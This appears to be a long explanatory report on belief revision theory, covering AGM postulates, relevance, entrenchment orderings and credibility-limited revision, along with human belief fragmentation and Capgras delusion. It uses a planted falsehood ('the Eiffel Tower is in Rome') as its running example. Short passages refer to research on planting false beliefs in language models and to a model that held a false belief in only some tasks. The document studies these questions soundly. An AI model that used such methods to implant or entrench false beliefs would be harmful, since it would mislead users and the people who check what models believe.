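Suppose a belief set K contains everything that follows from A and B together, where A and B have no vocabulary in common. If a new sentence C uses only A's vocabulary, then revising K to accept C changes only the beliefs that depend on A, and B is kept. In symbols, K ∗ C = (Cn(A) ∗′ C) + B, where Cn(A) is the set of A's consequences, ∗ is revision, ∗′ is revision within A's vocabulary, and + adds a sentence along with whatever then follows.

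Here ∗′ is revision within A's vocabulary. The agent revises A in the light of C and leaves B alone.

"Vocabulary" here means the elementary sentences from which the agent builds all the others. Parikh proved there is always a single finest way to divide them into unrelated groups. Suppose the elementary sentences are P, Q, R and S, and the agent believes P and "Q or R". The groups are {P}, {Q, R} and {S}. Q and R belong together because the agent believes that at least one of them is true without believing either in particular. It has no beliefs about S. News about Q can change what the agent believes about R but not about P.

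The division also reduces computation. Exact AGM revision is too slow for large systems in the worst case, but when a system's beliefs divide into many small groups, it has to revise only the few groups that the new information concerns.

Parikh showed that his axiom is compatible with the six basic postulates. Pavlos Peppas and co-authors proved in 2015 that it is compatible with all eight. They also analysed a weak and a strong reading of the axiom, which *Distance Semantics for Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* had already distinguished. On the weak reading, beliefs about rust stay as they are but may affect how the system revises its beliefs about the tower. The strong reading rules out that effect as well.

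Peppas and his co-authors also worked out exactly which plausibility rankings satisfy each reading. The main requirement for the weak reading is that if two possible worlds depart from the system's beliefs about the tower in the same way, but only one also departs from its beliefs about rust, that one ranks as less plausible. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) showed how to modify AGM operations so that they always satisfy Parikh's criterion. But *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) proved that the criterion conflicts with the most influential postulates for repeated revision.

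The axiom protects too little in some systems and too much in others. Aravanis (2023) points out that it does not constrain revision at all when a belief set cannot be divided into separate subjects. If beliefs like "Q or R" link every subject to every other, the axiom does not protect beliefs about rust.

In a system with firm opinions, however, the axiom can treat related beliefs as unrelated. Suppose the elementary sentences in the tower example are "The tower is in Paris", "The tower is in Rome", "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy". The fourth belief, that the tower stands in one place, then amounts to saying that these are not all true. The system has a firm opinion on each sentence, so each forms its own group. When the system accepts that the tower is in Rome, Parikh's axiom requires it to keep its opinions on the other three. It therefore believes that the tower is in both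 cities and gives up the fourth belief. This leaves the falsehood almost perfectly isolated without the system breaking any rule.

A different choice of elementary sentences gives a different result. In Parikh's example, his children Vikram and Uma have gone to a film together. He believes that they are together and not yet home, then finds Uma at home. If "Vikram and Uma are in the same place" is elementary, he keeps that belief and concludes that Vikram is home too. If the elementary sentences are instead "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", the axiom requires him to keep believing that Vikram is out. Likewise, if "The tower is in exactly one of the two cities" is elementary, the system keeps that belief and gives up Paris. Parikh's axiom preserves unrelated beliefs, but which beliefs count as unrelated depends on how one describes them.

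### Which beliefs depend on others

A belief set contains a belief's consequences but no record of where each belief came from. A *belief base* supplies that record by listing only the beliefs that the agent holds independently. The agent derives its other beliefs from this list and drops any that lose their support.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are identical. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

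The same can happen with the tower. Suppose two systems believe that visitors can see the Seine from the top. One read this in a guidebook and believes it independently of where the tower is, while the other inferred it from the tower's location in Paris. If both accept that the tower is in Rome, the second loses its belief about the view. The first can keep it, unless it also believes something that rules out the view, such as that nobody can see the Seine from Rome. An examiner who questioned both systems beforehand would have heard the same answers and could not have predicted the difference.

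Belief bases also protect unrelated beliefs more simply than Parikh's axiom does. If the base consists of the four beliefs about the tower and "Iron rusts", it does not contain "The tower is not in Rome, or iron does not rust", so even the cautious policy gives up only the four beliefs about the tower and keeps the one about rust.

A base can also represent a system that contradicts itself. An inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, so there is only one, but there are many inconsistent bases. A base can contain "The tower is in Paris", "The tower is in Rome" and "The tower is in only one city" without containing "Pigs fly". In *semi-revision*, the agent first adds the new sentence to its base, then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of its old beliefs. Such a system could add a planted falsehood and then discard it when restoring consistency.

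### Giving up a belief and taking it back

The most debated postulate in the theory is *Recovery*, which concerns contraction. It requires that K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, which means that an agent who gives up a belief and then takes it back regains everything it lost. That seems right for someone who briefly doubts that there is a dollar in her pocket, but it seems wrong in other cases. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book was a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. If she then learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery would restore her belief in both the son and the daughter, although her only evidence for them was the novel.

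Suppose a system has accepted the planted falsehood that the tower is in Rome and has come to believe that Italian engineers re-erected it there beside the Tiber. If it later gives up the belief that the tower is in Rome, it must also give up the story about the engineers. Awkwardly, Recovery still requires it to keep the sentence "If the tower is in Rome, Italian engineers re-erected it beside the Tiber", so accepting the falsehood again would bring back the whole story.

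The dispute over Recovery doesn't affect what happens when a system first accepts the falsehood. The system gives up "The tower is not in Rome", and the sentences that Recovery protects in that step all have the form "The tower is in Rome, or ...". These follow anyway once the system accepts that the tower is in Rome.

Contraction on belief bases does not generally satisfy Recovery, but Recovery is hard to avoid on belief sets. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an alternative called *severe withdrawal*, under which giving up one belief can mean losing an unrelated one. For example, a scholar might believe that her car is outside her house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, either giving up the belief about the car would make her lose the one about Shakespeare, or vice versa. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet found a plausible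 way to contract belief sets without Recovery.

### Is it really minimal change?

Rott (2000), in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, argues against the widespread view that theories like AGM rest on a principle of informational economy. Rott calls both versions of this principle dogmas. The first is that an agent should change its old beliefs as little as possible, and the second is that it should give up the least entrenched beliefs when it has a choice.

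The two extreme policies support him on the first version. An agent can satisfy every postulate while giving up nearly all its beliefs, so the postulates do not enforce minimal change. An agent that kept as many beliefs as possible would acquire an opinion about Caesar's left hand, so it is not clear that anyone should want literally minimal change.

*Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle* (Schulte, 2001) defines minimal change using a standard idea from decision theory, that a choice is acceptable if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. This definition yields weaker constraints than the AGM postulates, so some of those postulates must have a justification other than minimal change. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) cites a result by Kevin Kelly that stricter forms of minimal change can substantially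 limit what an agent is able to learn.

The postulates guarantee that the system will accept a planted falsehood, stay consistent, and keep all its existing beliefs if the falsehood is consistent with them. Otherwise, how much it loses depends on how it ranks its beliefs, so the postulates do not guarantee the small loss that the phrase "minimal change" suggests.

### Was the tower always in Rome?

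"The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could mean that the tower has always been there and everyone was mistaken, or that someone has moved it. Logicians often reserve the word *revision* for correcting a mistake and use *update* for changing beliefs to reflect a change in the world.

Revision and update follow different rules. Suppose you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you that it is a book, you can conclude that there is no magazine. If someone instead tells you that a colleague has since put a book on the table, you can't conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along. The news of a book is consistent with what you believed before, so Vacuity requires you to keep the belief that there is only one item. In an update you have to give that belief up, even though nothing contradicted it.

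Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each sentence. "The tower is in Paris in 1950" and "The tower is in Rome today" don't contradict each other, so the two readings of the planted falsehood affect different beliefs.

| Old belief | If the tower was always in Rome | If someone moved it to Rome last year |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel's company built the tower in Paris for the 1889 fair | Has to change | Can stay |
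| A photograph from 1950 shows the tower above the Seine | Has to change | Can stay |
| The tower is on the Champ de Mars today | Has to change | Has to change |
| Nobody has ever taken the tower down | Can stay | Has to change |

An update keeps the tower's history and adds a remarkable event, its move to Rome, which should have left evidence of its own, whereas a revision needs no move but rewrites more than a century of history. A system that places the tower in Rome and the 1889 fair in Paris has therefore not necessarily contradicted itself, since it may believe the tower was moved after the fair. To judge whether the system has absorbed the falsehood, an examiner would also have to ask it whether anyone ever moved the tower.

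## How does an entrenchment ordering decide what gives way?

The AGM postulates permit several ways of accepting that the tower is in Rome, and an *entrenchment ordering* determines which one the system uses. One belief is more entrenched than another if the system would keep the first and drop the second on learning that they are not both true. In 1988 Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out five conditions for such orderings and proved that any ordering that meets them determines every contraction and revision.

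### The five conditions

In the table, p ≤ q means q is at least as entrenched as p, and p < q means q is more entrenched. K is the system's belief set. Most of the reasons come from Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*.

| Condition | In symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | The ranking must not run in a circle |
| Dominance | If p entails q, then p ≤ q | Giving up q means giving up p as well, so giving up p alone loses less |
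| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p & q) or q ≤ (p & q) | The only way to give up "p and q" is to give up p or give up q |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | The system loses nothing by giving up a sentence it does not believe |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | The system must be able to give up anything except logic |

Together, Dominance and Conjunctiveness make "p and q" exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of p and q. A conjunction of a thousand equally entrenched beliefs is therefore as entrenched as any one of them. By contrast, if a thousand independent statements each have a probability of 99.9%, the probability that all of them are true is only about 37%.

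The first three conditions also imply that any two sentences can be compared. By Conjunctiveness, either p ≤ (p & q) or q ≤ (p & q). Since (p & q) entails both p and q, Dominance and Transitivity give p ≤ q in the first case and q ≤ p in the second.

### From an ordering to a revision

A system that gives up p keeps another belief q exactly when p < (p or q), meaning that p is less entrenched than "p or q". Gärdenfors admits that this comparison is somewhat counterintuitive, but "p or q" can be read as "if p is false, q is still true". The system keeps q if it would give up p before giving up that claim. It therefore keeps q whenever q is more entrenched than p, because "p or q" is always at least as entrenched as q.

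Rott studied a simpler rule, under which the system keeps q exactly when p < q. This is severe withdrawal, which can cost a system unrelated beliefs. For revision, however, the two rules give identical results. Both lead to the same test:

After accepting p, the system believes q exactly when "if p then q" is more entrenched than "not p".

The test follows from the Levi identity. Once the system has added p, q follows if "if p then q" survived the contraction by "not p". Under Rott's rule, "if p then q" survives if it is more entrenched than "not p". Gärdenfors and Makinson's rule instead requires "not p, or if p then q" to be more entrenched than "not p", but that disjunction is logically equivalent to "if p then q".

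*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) uses an equivalent test that is easier to apply: whether "if p then q" is more entrenched than "if p then not q". To find out whether a system will still believe that iron rusts after it accepts that the tower is in Rome, we check whether "If the tower is in Rome, iron rusts" is more entrenched than "If the tower is in Rome, iron does not rust".

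We can also work backwards from a system's behaviour to its ordering. If the system loses p when it has to give up "p and q", then p is no more entrenched than q. Gärdenfors and Makinson showed that orderings that satisfy the five conditions correspond exactly to contractions that satisfy all eight AGM postulates.

### Ranking worlds instead of sentences

Adam Grove (1988) found a model that is easier to work with. He arranged possible worlds in nested spheres. The innermost sphere contains the worlds in which everything the system believes is true, and each larger sphere adds less plausible ones. We can rank the worlds by layer, counting outwards from 0. To accept p, the system finds the lowest-ranked worlds in which p is true, and then believes whatever is true in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that this gives exactly the same revisions as an entrenchment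 ordering.

A belief's entrenchment is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false. A conjunction is therefore only as entrenched as its less entrenched part, because "p and q" is false whenever either part is. The definition also explains the test for revision. "Not p" is false wherever p is true, while "if p then q" is false only where p is true and q is false. So "if p then q" is more entrenched than "not p" exactly when q is true in all the most plausible worlds where p is true.

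### The tower and the guidebook

Suppose a system has opinions only about where the tower is and where a certain guidebook puts it. There are four possible worlds.

| World | Where the tower is | Where the guidebook puts it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paris | Paris | 0 |
| B | Rome | Rome | 1 |
| C | Paris | Rome | 2 |
| D | Rome | Paris | 3 |

Only A has rank 0, so the system believes that the tower is in Paris, that the guidebook puts it there, and that the guidebook is therefore correct. The ranks suit someone who trusts guidebooks, because the two worlds where the guidebook is correct are more plausible than the two where it is wrong.

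Now someone gets the system to accept that the tower is in Rome. That is true in B and D, and B is more plausible, so the system moves to B. It still trusts the guidebook, and now believes that the guidebook puts the tower in Rome, even though nobody told it anything about the guidebook's text.

Swapping the ranks of B and D gives an ordering that suits someone who clearly remembers the page but knows that guidebooks contain mistakes. D is now the most plausible world with the tower in Rome. After accepting the falsehood, the system still believes that the guidebook puts the tower in Paris, but it concludes that the guidebook is wrong.

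The entrenchment of each sentence follows from the ranks.

| Sentence | Original ranks | B and D swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is not in Rome | 1 | 1 |
| The guidebook puts it in Paris | 1 | 2 |
| The guidebook is correct | 2 | 1 |
| If the tower is in Rome, the guidebook puts it in Paris | 1 | 3 |
| If the tower is in Rome, the guidebook is correct | 3 | 1 |

With the original ranks, "If the tower is in Rome, the guidebook is correct" has rank 3 and "The tower is not in Rome" has rank 1. The first is more entrenched, so the system keeps its trust in the guidebook. "If the tower is in Rome, the guidebook puts it in Paris" also has rank 1, so it is no more entrenched than "The tower is not in Rome", and the system gives up its belief about what the guidebook says. If B and D swap ranks, the system keeps that belief and gives up its trust in the guidebook.

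In both cases, the system started with the same beliefs, accepted the same falsehood and satisfied every AGM postulate. The ordering determined which related belief it gave up. The system could not have kept both under any ordering, because a guidebook that puts the tower in Paris cannot be correct if the tower is in Rome. If B and D had the same rank, the system would have kept neither and had no view about what the guidebook says.

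The same device explains why Abe and Bob, who had identical beliefs about the steel subsidy, revised them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in a theory of belief sets, Abe gives priority to the belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy, while Bob gives priority to the belief that she will vote with her party.

A system that stops trusting the guidebook about the tower must also decide how far to trust the rest of it. Gärdenfors illustrates this kind of choice with a database that contains the claim that all European swans are white. Someone then traps a black swan in Sweden. Giving up the general claim still leaves a choice between keeping "All European swans except the one in the trap are white" and keeping only the weaker "All European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white". Similarly, the system might conclude that the guidebook is wrong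 only about the tower, or that it is unreliable about Paris in general. The first conclusion comes closer to isolating the false belief because it makes a narrower exception.

### The less entrenched belief sometimes survives

In both versions of the example, the system gave up either its belief about the text or its trust in the guidebook, whichever was less entrenched. Gärdenfors and Makinson described this as the guiding idea of their construction. Rott called it the second of two "dogmas" and showed that it is false in general.

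The guidebook can illustrate his point. Rank the worlds in the order A, C, D, B, with A at 0 and B at 3. The system now thinks that the likeliest error is a misprint that puts the tower in Rome when it is really in Paris. Consider two of its beliefs:

- The guidebook puts the tower in Paris. This is false in C, so its entrenchment is 1.
- If the guidebook puts the tower in Paris, it is in Paris. This is false only in D, so its entrenchment is 2.

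Together they imply that the tower is in Paris, so the system must give up at least one of them when it accepts that the tower is in Rome. The most plausible world with the tower in Rome is D, where the guidebook says it is in Paris. The system therefore keeps the less entrenched belief and gives up the more entrenched one.

This is reasonable, since the belief about the text was weakly entrenched only because of a possible misprint in a world where the tower is in Paris. Once the system accepts that the tower is in Rome, that world no longer matters. Rott proved that such pairs exist whenever the belief that the new sentence contradicts is not among the system's least entrenched and the system keeps something beyond the new sentence and its consequences.

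An examiner trying to predict what a planted falsehood will displace would therefore do better to ask what the system thinks would be true if the tower were in Rome. Knowing how reluctant the system is to give up each related belief is not enough to make that prediction.

### How entrenched is the falsehood itself?

The AGM postulates determine very little about how the ranking should change after a revision, and that change affects whether the falsehood lasts. Almeida and Casals describe three policies for it. Suppose the system starts with the original ranks, accepts that the tower is in Rome, and then reads in the guidebook that it is in Paris.

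| Policy | What happens to the ranking | New order | After reading the guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Only the most plausible Rome worlds move to the front | B, A, C, D | The tower is in Paris |
| Moderate | All the Rome worlds move ahead of all the Paris worlds | B, D, A, C | The tower is in Rome and the guidebook is wrong |
| Radical | The Paris worlds drop out altogether | B, D | The tower is in Rome and the guidebook is wrong |

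The conservative policy gives a new belief the lowest entrenchment a belief can have, so the falsehood is easy to remove. Rott objects that this favours old beliefs over new ones. He cites an example from Darwiche and Pearl in which a system with no prior beliefs learns that Fred is a bird, then that he is red, and then that he is not a bird. Under the conservative policy, the system then stops believing that Fred is red, although whether he is a bird has no bearing on his colour. Under the radical policy, a falsehood becomes permanent.

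According to *Ranking Theory*, Wolfgang Spohn developed a theory of numerical ranks to fix a problem in AGM theory. In his theory the gaps between ranks matter, and each new sentence comes with a number that sets how firmly the system should believe it. If the system accepts with firmness n that the tower is in Rome, B moves to rank 0, D to 2, A to n and C to n + 2. When the system then reads "Paris" in the guidebook, only A and D remain possible. The system goes back to Paris if n is less than 2 and keeps the falsehood if n is more than 2, so the falsehood survives only if it was planted firmly enough.

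### When should a system refuse?

A system whose ordering satisfies all five conditions never rejects a consistent sentence. Even if the most plausible world with the tower in Rome had rank 1,000, the system would still accept the sentence "The tower is in Rome."

Hansson and colleagues studied systems that can refuse. In *credibility-limited revision*, some sentences are credible and others are not. If a new sentence is credible, the system revises its beliefs in the usual way. Otherwise, its beliefs stay exactly as they were. The authors consider several conditions on which sentences count as credible:

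- Whatever follows from a credible sentence is also credible.
- If "p or q" is credible, then at least one of p and q is credible.
- No contradiction is credible.

Two sentences can each be credible even though their conjunction is not, as with "The coin landed heads" and "The coin landed tails".

If these conditions hold and logically equivalent sentences are treated alike, there are two other ways to describe the same systems. One is to list some core beliefs and count a sentence as credible if it is consistent with them, much as in Makinson's screened revision. The other is to list some credible worlds and count a sentence as credible if it is true in at least one of them.

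Hansson and colleagues build refusal into an entrenchment ordering by dropping Maximality, so that ordinary beliefs can be as entrenched as logical truths. The system then refuses p if "not p" is maximally entrenched. In Grove's picture, some worlds lie outside every sphere, and the system refuses any sentence that is true only in those worlds.

Suppose the system is certain in this sense that the guidebook is correct. That rules out C and D but leaves B, so the system can still accept that the tower is in Rome. If it is certain only that the guidebook puts the tower in Paris, that rules out B and C but leaves D, so it can still accept the falsehood. If it is certain of both, only A remains, and it has to reject the claim that the tower is in Rome.

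Refusal also requires a change to the postulates. Hansson and colleagues imagine someone who refuses to believe that there is a living dinosaur in Australia, but has no opinion on whether a tree species from the time of the dinosaurs still grows there. If she hears that both exist there, she might reasonably dismiss the whole report. But Subexpansion would require her to believe in the tree, because hearing about the dinosaur alone leaves her beliefs unchanged, and those beliefs are consistent with the tree. The authors therefore apply Subexpansion only when the system accepts the first sentence.

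Other models make refusal depend on more than a fixed list. Gärdenfors describes a model by Julia Galliers in which a listener decides whether to accept a statement by considering how coherent its beliefs would be afterwards and whether the source is reliable. In *Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, Booth, Fermé and colleagues let a refused statement become more plausible before the system believes it, so repeating a falsehood could gradually weaken resistance to it. Language models also resist some falsehoods more than others. Slocum and colleagues found that implausible claims were harder to plant.

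The ability to refuse protects a system only if its maximally entrenched beliefs are true. If someone plants "The tower is in Rome" with maximal entrenchment, the system will refuse every correction.

### Where does the ordering come from?

Gärdenfors originally proposed that entrenchment reflects how useful a belief is for planning and inquiry. Even if a system is equally certain of two beliefs, it may rely on one far more than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this in terms of explanatory power and informational value. An agent that has to choose between a law of nature and a single factual statement should generally keep the law.

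Explanatory power alone cannot determine entrenchment, because Dominance prevents a belief from being more entrenched than anything it entails. "All European swans are white" explains the colour of a great many birds, but it cannot be more entrenched than "If the bird in the trap is a European swan, it is white". A law can still be more entrenched than an observation that conflicts with it.

Another possible measure of entrenchment is how many other beliefs depend on a given belief. By this measure, an isolated falsehood would be very weakly entrenched, since nothing depends on it, and it would be among the first beliefs the system gives up in a conflict. An absorbed falsehood would be harder to remove because other beliefs depend on it. Someone could also entrench a falsehood deliberately by planting further claims that depend on it. But a simple count gives a trivial dependent belief as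 much weight as an important one.

*Ranking Theory* instead describes entrenchment as how firmly an agent holds a belief. This can differ from how useful the belief is. A traveller with only one guidebook needs it to be reliable, but that need is not evidence that it is. If usefulness determined the ordering, the traveller would keep trusting the guidebook after accepting that the tower is in Rome, and would conclude that the guidebook must put it there. It would be odd to believe this merely because it makes the trip easier to plan.

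### Can a single ranking cover everything?

The requirement that every two sentences be comparable is hard to defend. A system would have to rank "Iron rusts" against "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" by how readily it would give them up, although it may never have to choose between them. The number of comparisons also grows very quickly with the number of elementary sentences. Just 20 of them produce 1,048,576 possible worlds to rank.

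*Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision* (Lindström and Rabinowicz, 1991) drops the requirement. Grove's nested spheres then become overlapping ellipses, and there can be several equally reasonable ways to accept the same sentence. In the guidebook example, a system that cannot compare B with D could reasonably move to either. Ranking them equally would instead leave the system with no view about the guidebook's text. Without full comparability, knowing a system's complete ordering may not be enough to predict what it will give up.

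Another difficulty is that the ordering may only redescribe the system's behaviour. Rott notes that entrenchment resembles revealed preference, which economists infer from people's choices. If the only evidence that trust in the guidebook was weakly entrenched is that the system gave it up, weak entrenchment does not explain why it did so. The theory still makes testable predictions, because the five conditions connect different choices. For example, if a system would give up p rather than q, and q rather than r, it should also give up p rather than r.

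Almeida and Casals, citing Rott, add that a single fixed ordering can misrepresent how the importance of beliefs varies with context. Someone planning a holiday may care most about whether the guidebook is reliable, while a proofreader with the page open will hold on to the belief about what the page says. If a system's ordering changes in this way, the same falsehood could displace different beliefs in different settings. The system might even compartmentalise the falsehood, accepting that the tower is in Rome in one setting and rejecting it in another.

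## Do human minds keep false beliefs apart from the rest?

AGM theory assumes that an agent has a single, consistent belief set. *Fragmentation and the preface paradox* calls this kind of assumption the "Unified Picture" and finds it in Bayesian theory and decision theory too. No person fits this picture, because people miss consequences of what they believe, fail to recall things they know, and contradict themselves without noticing. A false belief can therefore survive in a person in ways that it could not in an ideal agent.

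### Why nobody can check everything

*The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) contrasted specialised systems, called modules, with the general thinking that settles what a person believes. A module such as the one for vision works fast and uses only its own store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them and know they are equal.

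Fodor thought that *belief fixation*, the process of settling what to believe, has no such walls. Any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other, so a fact about plants could bear on a theory about stars if someone found the connection. Fodor also took from Quine's web the idea that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on features of the whole system, such as its simplicity.

These two features make belief fixation very hard to compute. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes, who concludes that Moriarty is the criminal by drawing on what he knows about fingerprints, blood stains and human motives. Any of his beliefs might be relevant, but he somehow retrieves the few that are without searching through all of them. Nobody has a good general rule for doing this. In 1983 Fodor wrote that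 cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on belief fixation, and suspected that only modules would ever be understood. He developed the problem further in a book published in 2000.

If Fodor is right, evidence against the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome could come from anywhere in a person's memory, such as a film that takes place in Paris or a friend's holiday story. But people search only a small part of their memory at a time, so the false belief can survive as long as they don't recall anything that contradicts it.

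### A street and a railway

The philosopher David Lewis found a contradiction of this kind among his own beliefs. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he wrote that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet Lewis did not believe every sentence, as he would have if he had believed everything that follows from them in classical logic.

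He explained this by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. The belief about the street was in one fragment, the belief about the railway was in another, and the belief that the street and the railway were parallel was in both. Since no fragment contained all three beliefs, he never believed the contradiction. When he eventually put the three beliefs together, he gave up two of them, although giving up one would have restored consistency, and concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast-southwest.

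Robert Stalnaker used fragments in a similar way in *Inquiry* (1984). For Stalnaker, beliefs are dispositions to act, and one person's dispositions can come from several separate belief states. Someone may believe p in one state and "if p then q" in another without believing q in either. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that models of this kind are better than unified ones at handling any case in which people can use a piece of information for some purposes but not others.

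Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn the idea into a method for describing people. Their *access table* lists the situations in which a person has to act or answer, and the information the person can immediately use in each. The table below combines three of their examples.

| Person | Situation | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden | She lives in apartment 23-H |
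| Jack | Someone asks who lives in apartment 23-H | Nothing relevant |
| A cyclist | Turning right | Start by steering left |
| A cyclist | Explaining how to turn right | Start by steering right |
| A witness | Picking the culprit from a line-up | He had a thin, bearded face |
| A witness | Helping an artist draw the culprit | He had a fat, beardless face |

Jack has only failed to recall something, but the cyclist has held a false belief for years. Every right turn is evidence against what most cyclists would say about turning. The false belief survives because cyclists do not use it when they ride, and do not draw on their riding skill when they explain turning. In much the same way, the language model calculated with a false law of gravity but rejected the law when asked to criticise it.

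The false belief can survive without stubbornness or excuses because the cyclist has never had to defend it. The cyclist might drop it at once after paying attention to the handlebars during a turn. In this report's terms, the belief is compartmentalised, and it lasts only until a task requires both pieces of information.

### Is a fragment anything more than a description?

Critics object that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain. If we give the cyclist one fragment for riding and another for talking just because what the cyclist says doesn't match how the cyclist rides, we have learned nothing new. An access table with enough rows could fit any behaviour.

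Elga and Rayo answer that the situations in a good table must be narrow enough to capture what the person does but broad enough to reveal a pattern. They deliberately say nothing about the mechanism, and do not claim that each row corresponds to a part of the mind. In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they give each situation its own set of probabilities, so that a person can make reasonable decisions in each without being consistent across all of them.

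In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue from evidence in cognitive science that the mind stores beliefs in many separate structures instead of a single web. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but calls them a "crude simplification". His example is a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate. The player knows the rules and can see the board, so the problem is access rather than ignorance, but it is not obvious that the missing step was stored in another fragment.

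The complaint has some merit when the aim is prediction. An access table records where a falsehood has already shown up. To predict whether it will show up in a new situation, we need to know why the person failed to connect it with their other beliefs, which the table doesn't include.

### One strange belief

Clinical cases are a harder test because relatives and doctors keep presenting the person with contrary evidence. In *Capgras delusion*, someone believes that a person close to them, often a spouse, has been replaced by an identical-looking stranger. The delusion is *monothematic*, meaning it concerns a single topic. Davies and Egan (2013), in *Delusion*, describe such cases as "islands of delusion in a sea of apparent normality".

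Seeing a familiar face normally produces a response in the autonomic nervous system, which researchers can measure as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Four studies found that people with Capgras delusion respond no more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Coltheart and colleagues think that brain damage has disconnected face recognition from the autonomic system. A man with this damage recognises his wife's features, but his body reacts as it would to a stranger. On their account, he doesn't notice the missing reaction, and the first thing he is aware of is the thought that this woman is not his wife.

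The missing response cannot be the whole explanation. Patients with damage to the ventromedial part of the frontal lobes lack it too, yet they still identify their families correctly. Coltheart and colleagues list seven delusions, each linked to an impairment that some people have without the delusion. They therefore favour a *two-factor theory*. One factor, which differs from delusion to delusion, gives rise to the strange idea. The other, which they think all these delusions share, is an impaired ability to revise beliefs in light of new evidence.

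### The arithmetic of an impostor

Coltheart and colleagues use Bayes's rule to argue that the man's initial conclusion is reasonable. He has two hypotheses, that the woman is a stranger and that she is his wife. In their illustration, he starts out 99% sure that she is his wife. The missing response has a probability of 999 in 1,000 if she is a stranger and 1 in 1,000 if she is his wife. The odds on a stranger become

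(1/99) × (999/1) = 999/99,

or about ten to one.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability, and 1 in 100 seems very high for the idea that a lookalike has replaced the man's wife. If he started at 1 in 100,000, the same evidence would raise the probability only to about 1%. In *Delusional Inference*, McKay criticises the account and proposes instead that people with delusions give too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the data and too little to how plausible it was beforehand. On this view, the faulty reasoning occurs when the man adopts the belief.

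Coltheart and colleagues place the fault later, in how the man responds to evidence against his belief. His friends tell him that the woman is his wife. She wears his wife's ring and remembers things only his wife could know. Suppose he is now 99% sure that she is a stranger, and that such evidence has a probability of 1% if she is a stranger and 90% if she is his wife. If he accepts the evidence and applies Bayes's rule, his confidence that she is a stranger falls to about 52%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would lower it to about 1%.

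They suggest that the ventromedial patients reason in this way and soon drop the idea, while people with Capgras delusion never accept that their beliefs have to fit the new evidence. A patient with Capgras delusion who is asked how he knows the woman is a stranger often mentions differences in her looks or habits that do not exist. Nobody has tested whether the ventromedial patients ever believed they were seeing a stranger. Davies and Egan point out that if they never did, the second factor must help explain why people adopt the delusion as well as why they keep it.

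Coltheart and colleagues argue that someone who cannot revise beliefs properly can have just one delusion because the ability is weakened, not destroyed. Even a weakened system can get rid of most odd thoughts, since they pass quickly, but the man's body fails to respond every time he sees his wife. Their evidence includes a patient known as AR, who believed after a stroke that her paralysed left arm was her mother's. When doctors put ice water in her left ear, which activates parts of the right side of the brain, she said that the arm was her own, but two hours later the delusion had returned.

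Coltheart and colleagues also present their model as a reply to Fodor's pessimism about explaining belief fixation. The reply is only partial, because Fodor's problem was how a mind finds the relevant beliefs among all the others, and they choose the two hypotheses and the relevant evidence themselves. They also admit that their account does not explain where hypotheses come from.

### When keeping a belief apart helps to remove it

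Lewis's fragments kept his mistaken beliefs away from what contradicted them. Capgras delusion does not fit that pattern, since the patient repeatedly hears the contrary evidence. Davies and Egan offer almost the opposite explanation, that the delusional belief may persist because of a "failure of compartmentalization".

The argument starts from the idea that people often automatically believe what they see or hear and evaluate it afterwards. According to Elga and Rayo, Egan suggested in 2008 that minds which form beliefs this way may need to be fragmented, because perception is sometimes wrong. If a new belief immediately changed all the others, a person would have to judge it by standards it had already altered. Keeping it apart for a while leaves the old beliefs intact, so the person can use them to assess it.

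Figures from Coltheart and colleagues illustrate how much this could matter. Once the man is 99% sure that the woman is a stranger, he should give his friends' testimony a probability of just under 2% before he hears it. The testimony will seem so surprising that he may suspect a mistake or a plot. If he could still consult his old beliefs, from when he was 99% sure that she was his wife, the probability would be about 89%, and the testimony would not surprise him.

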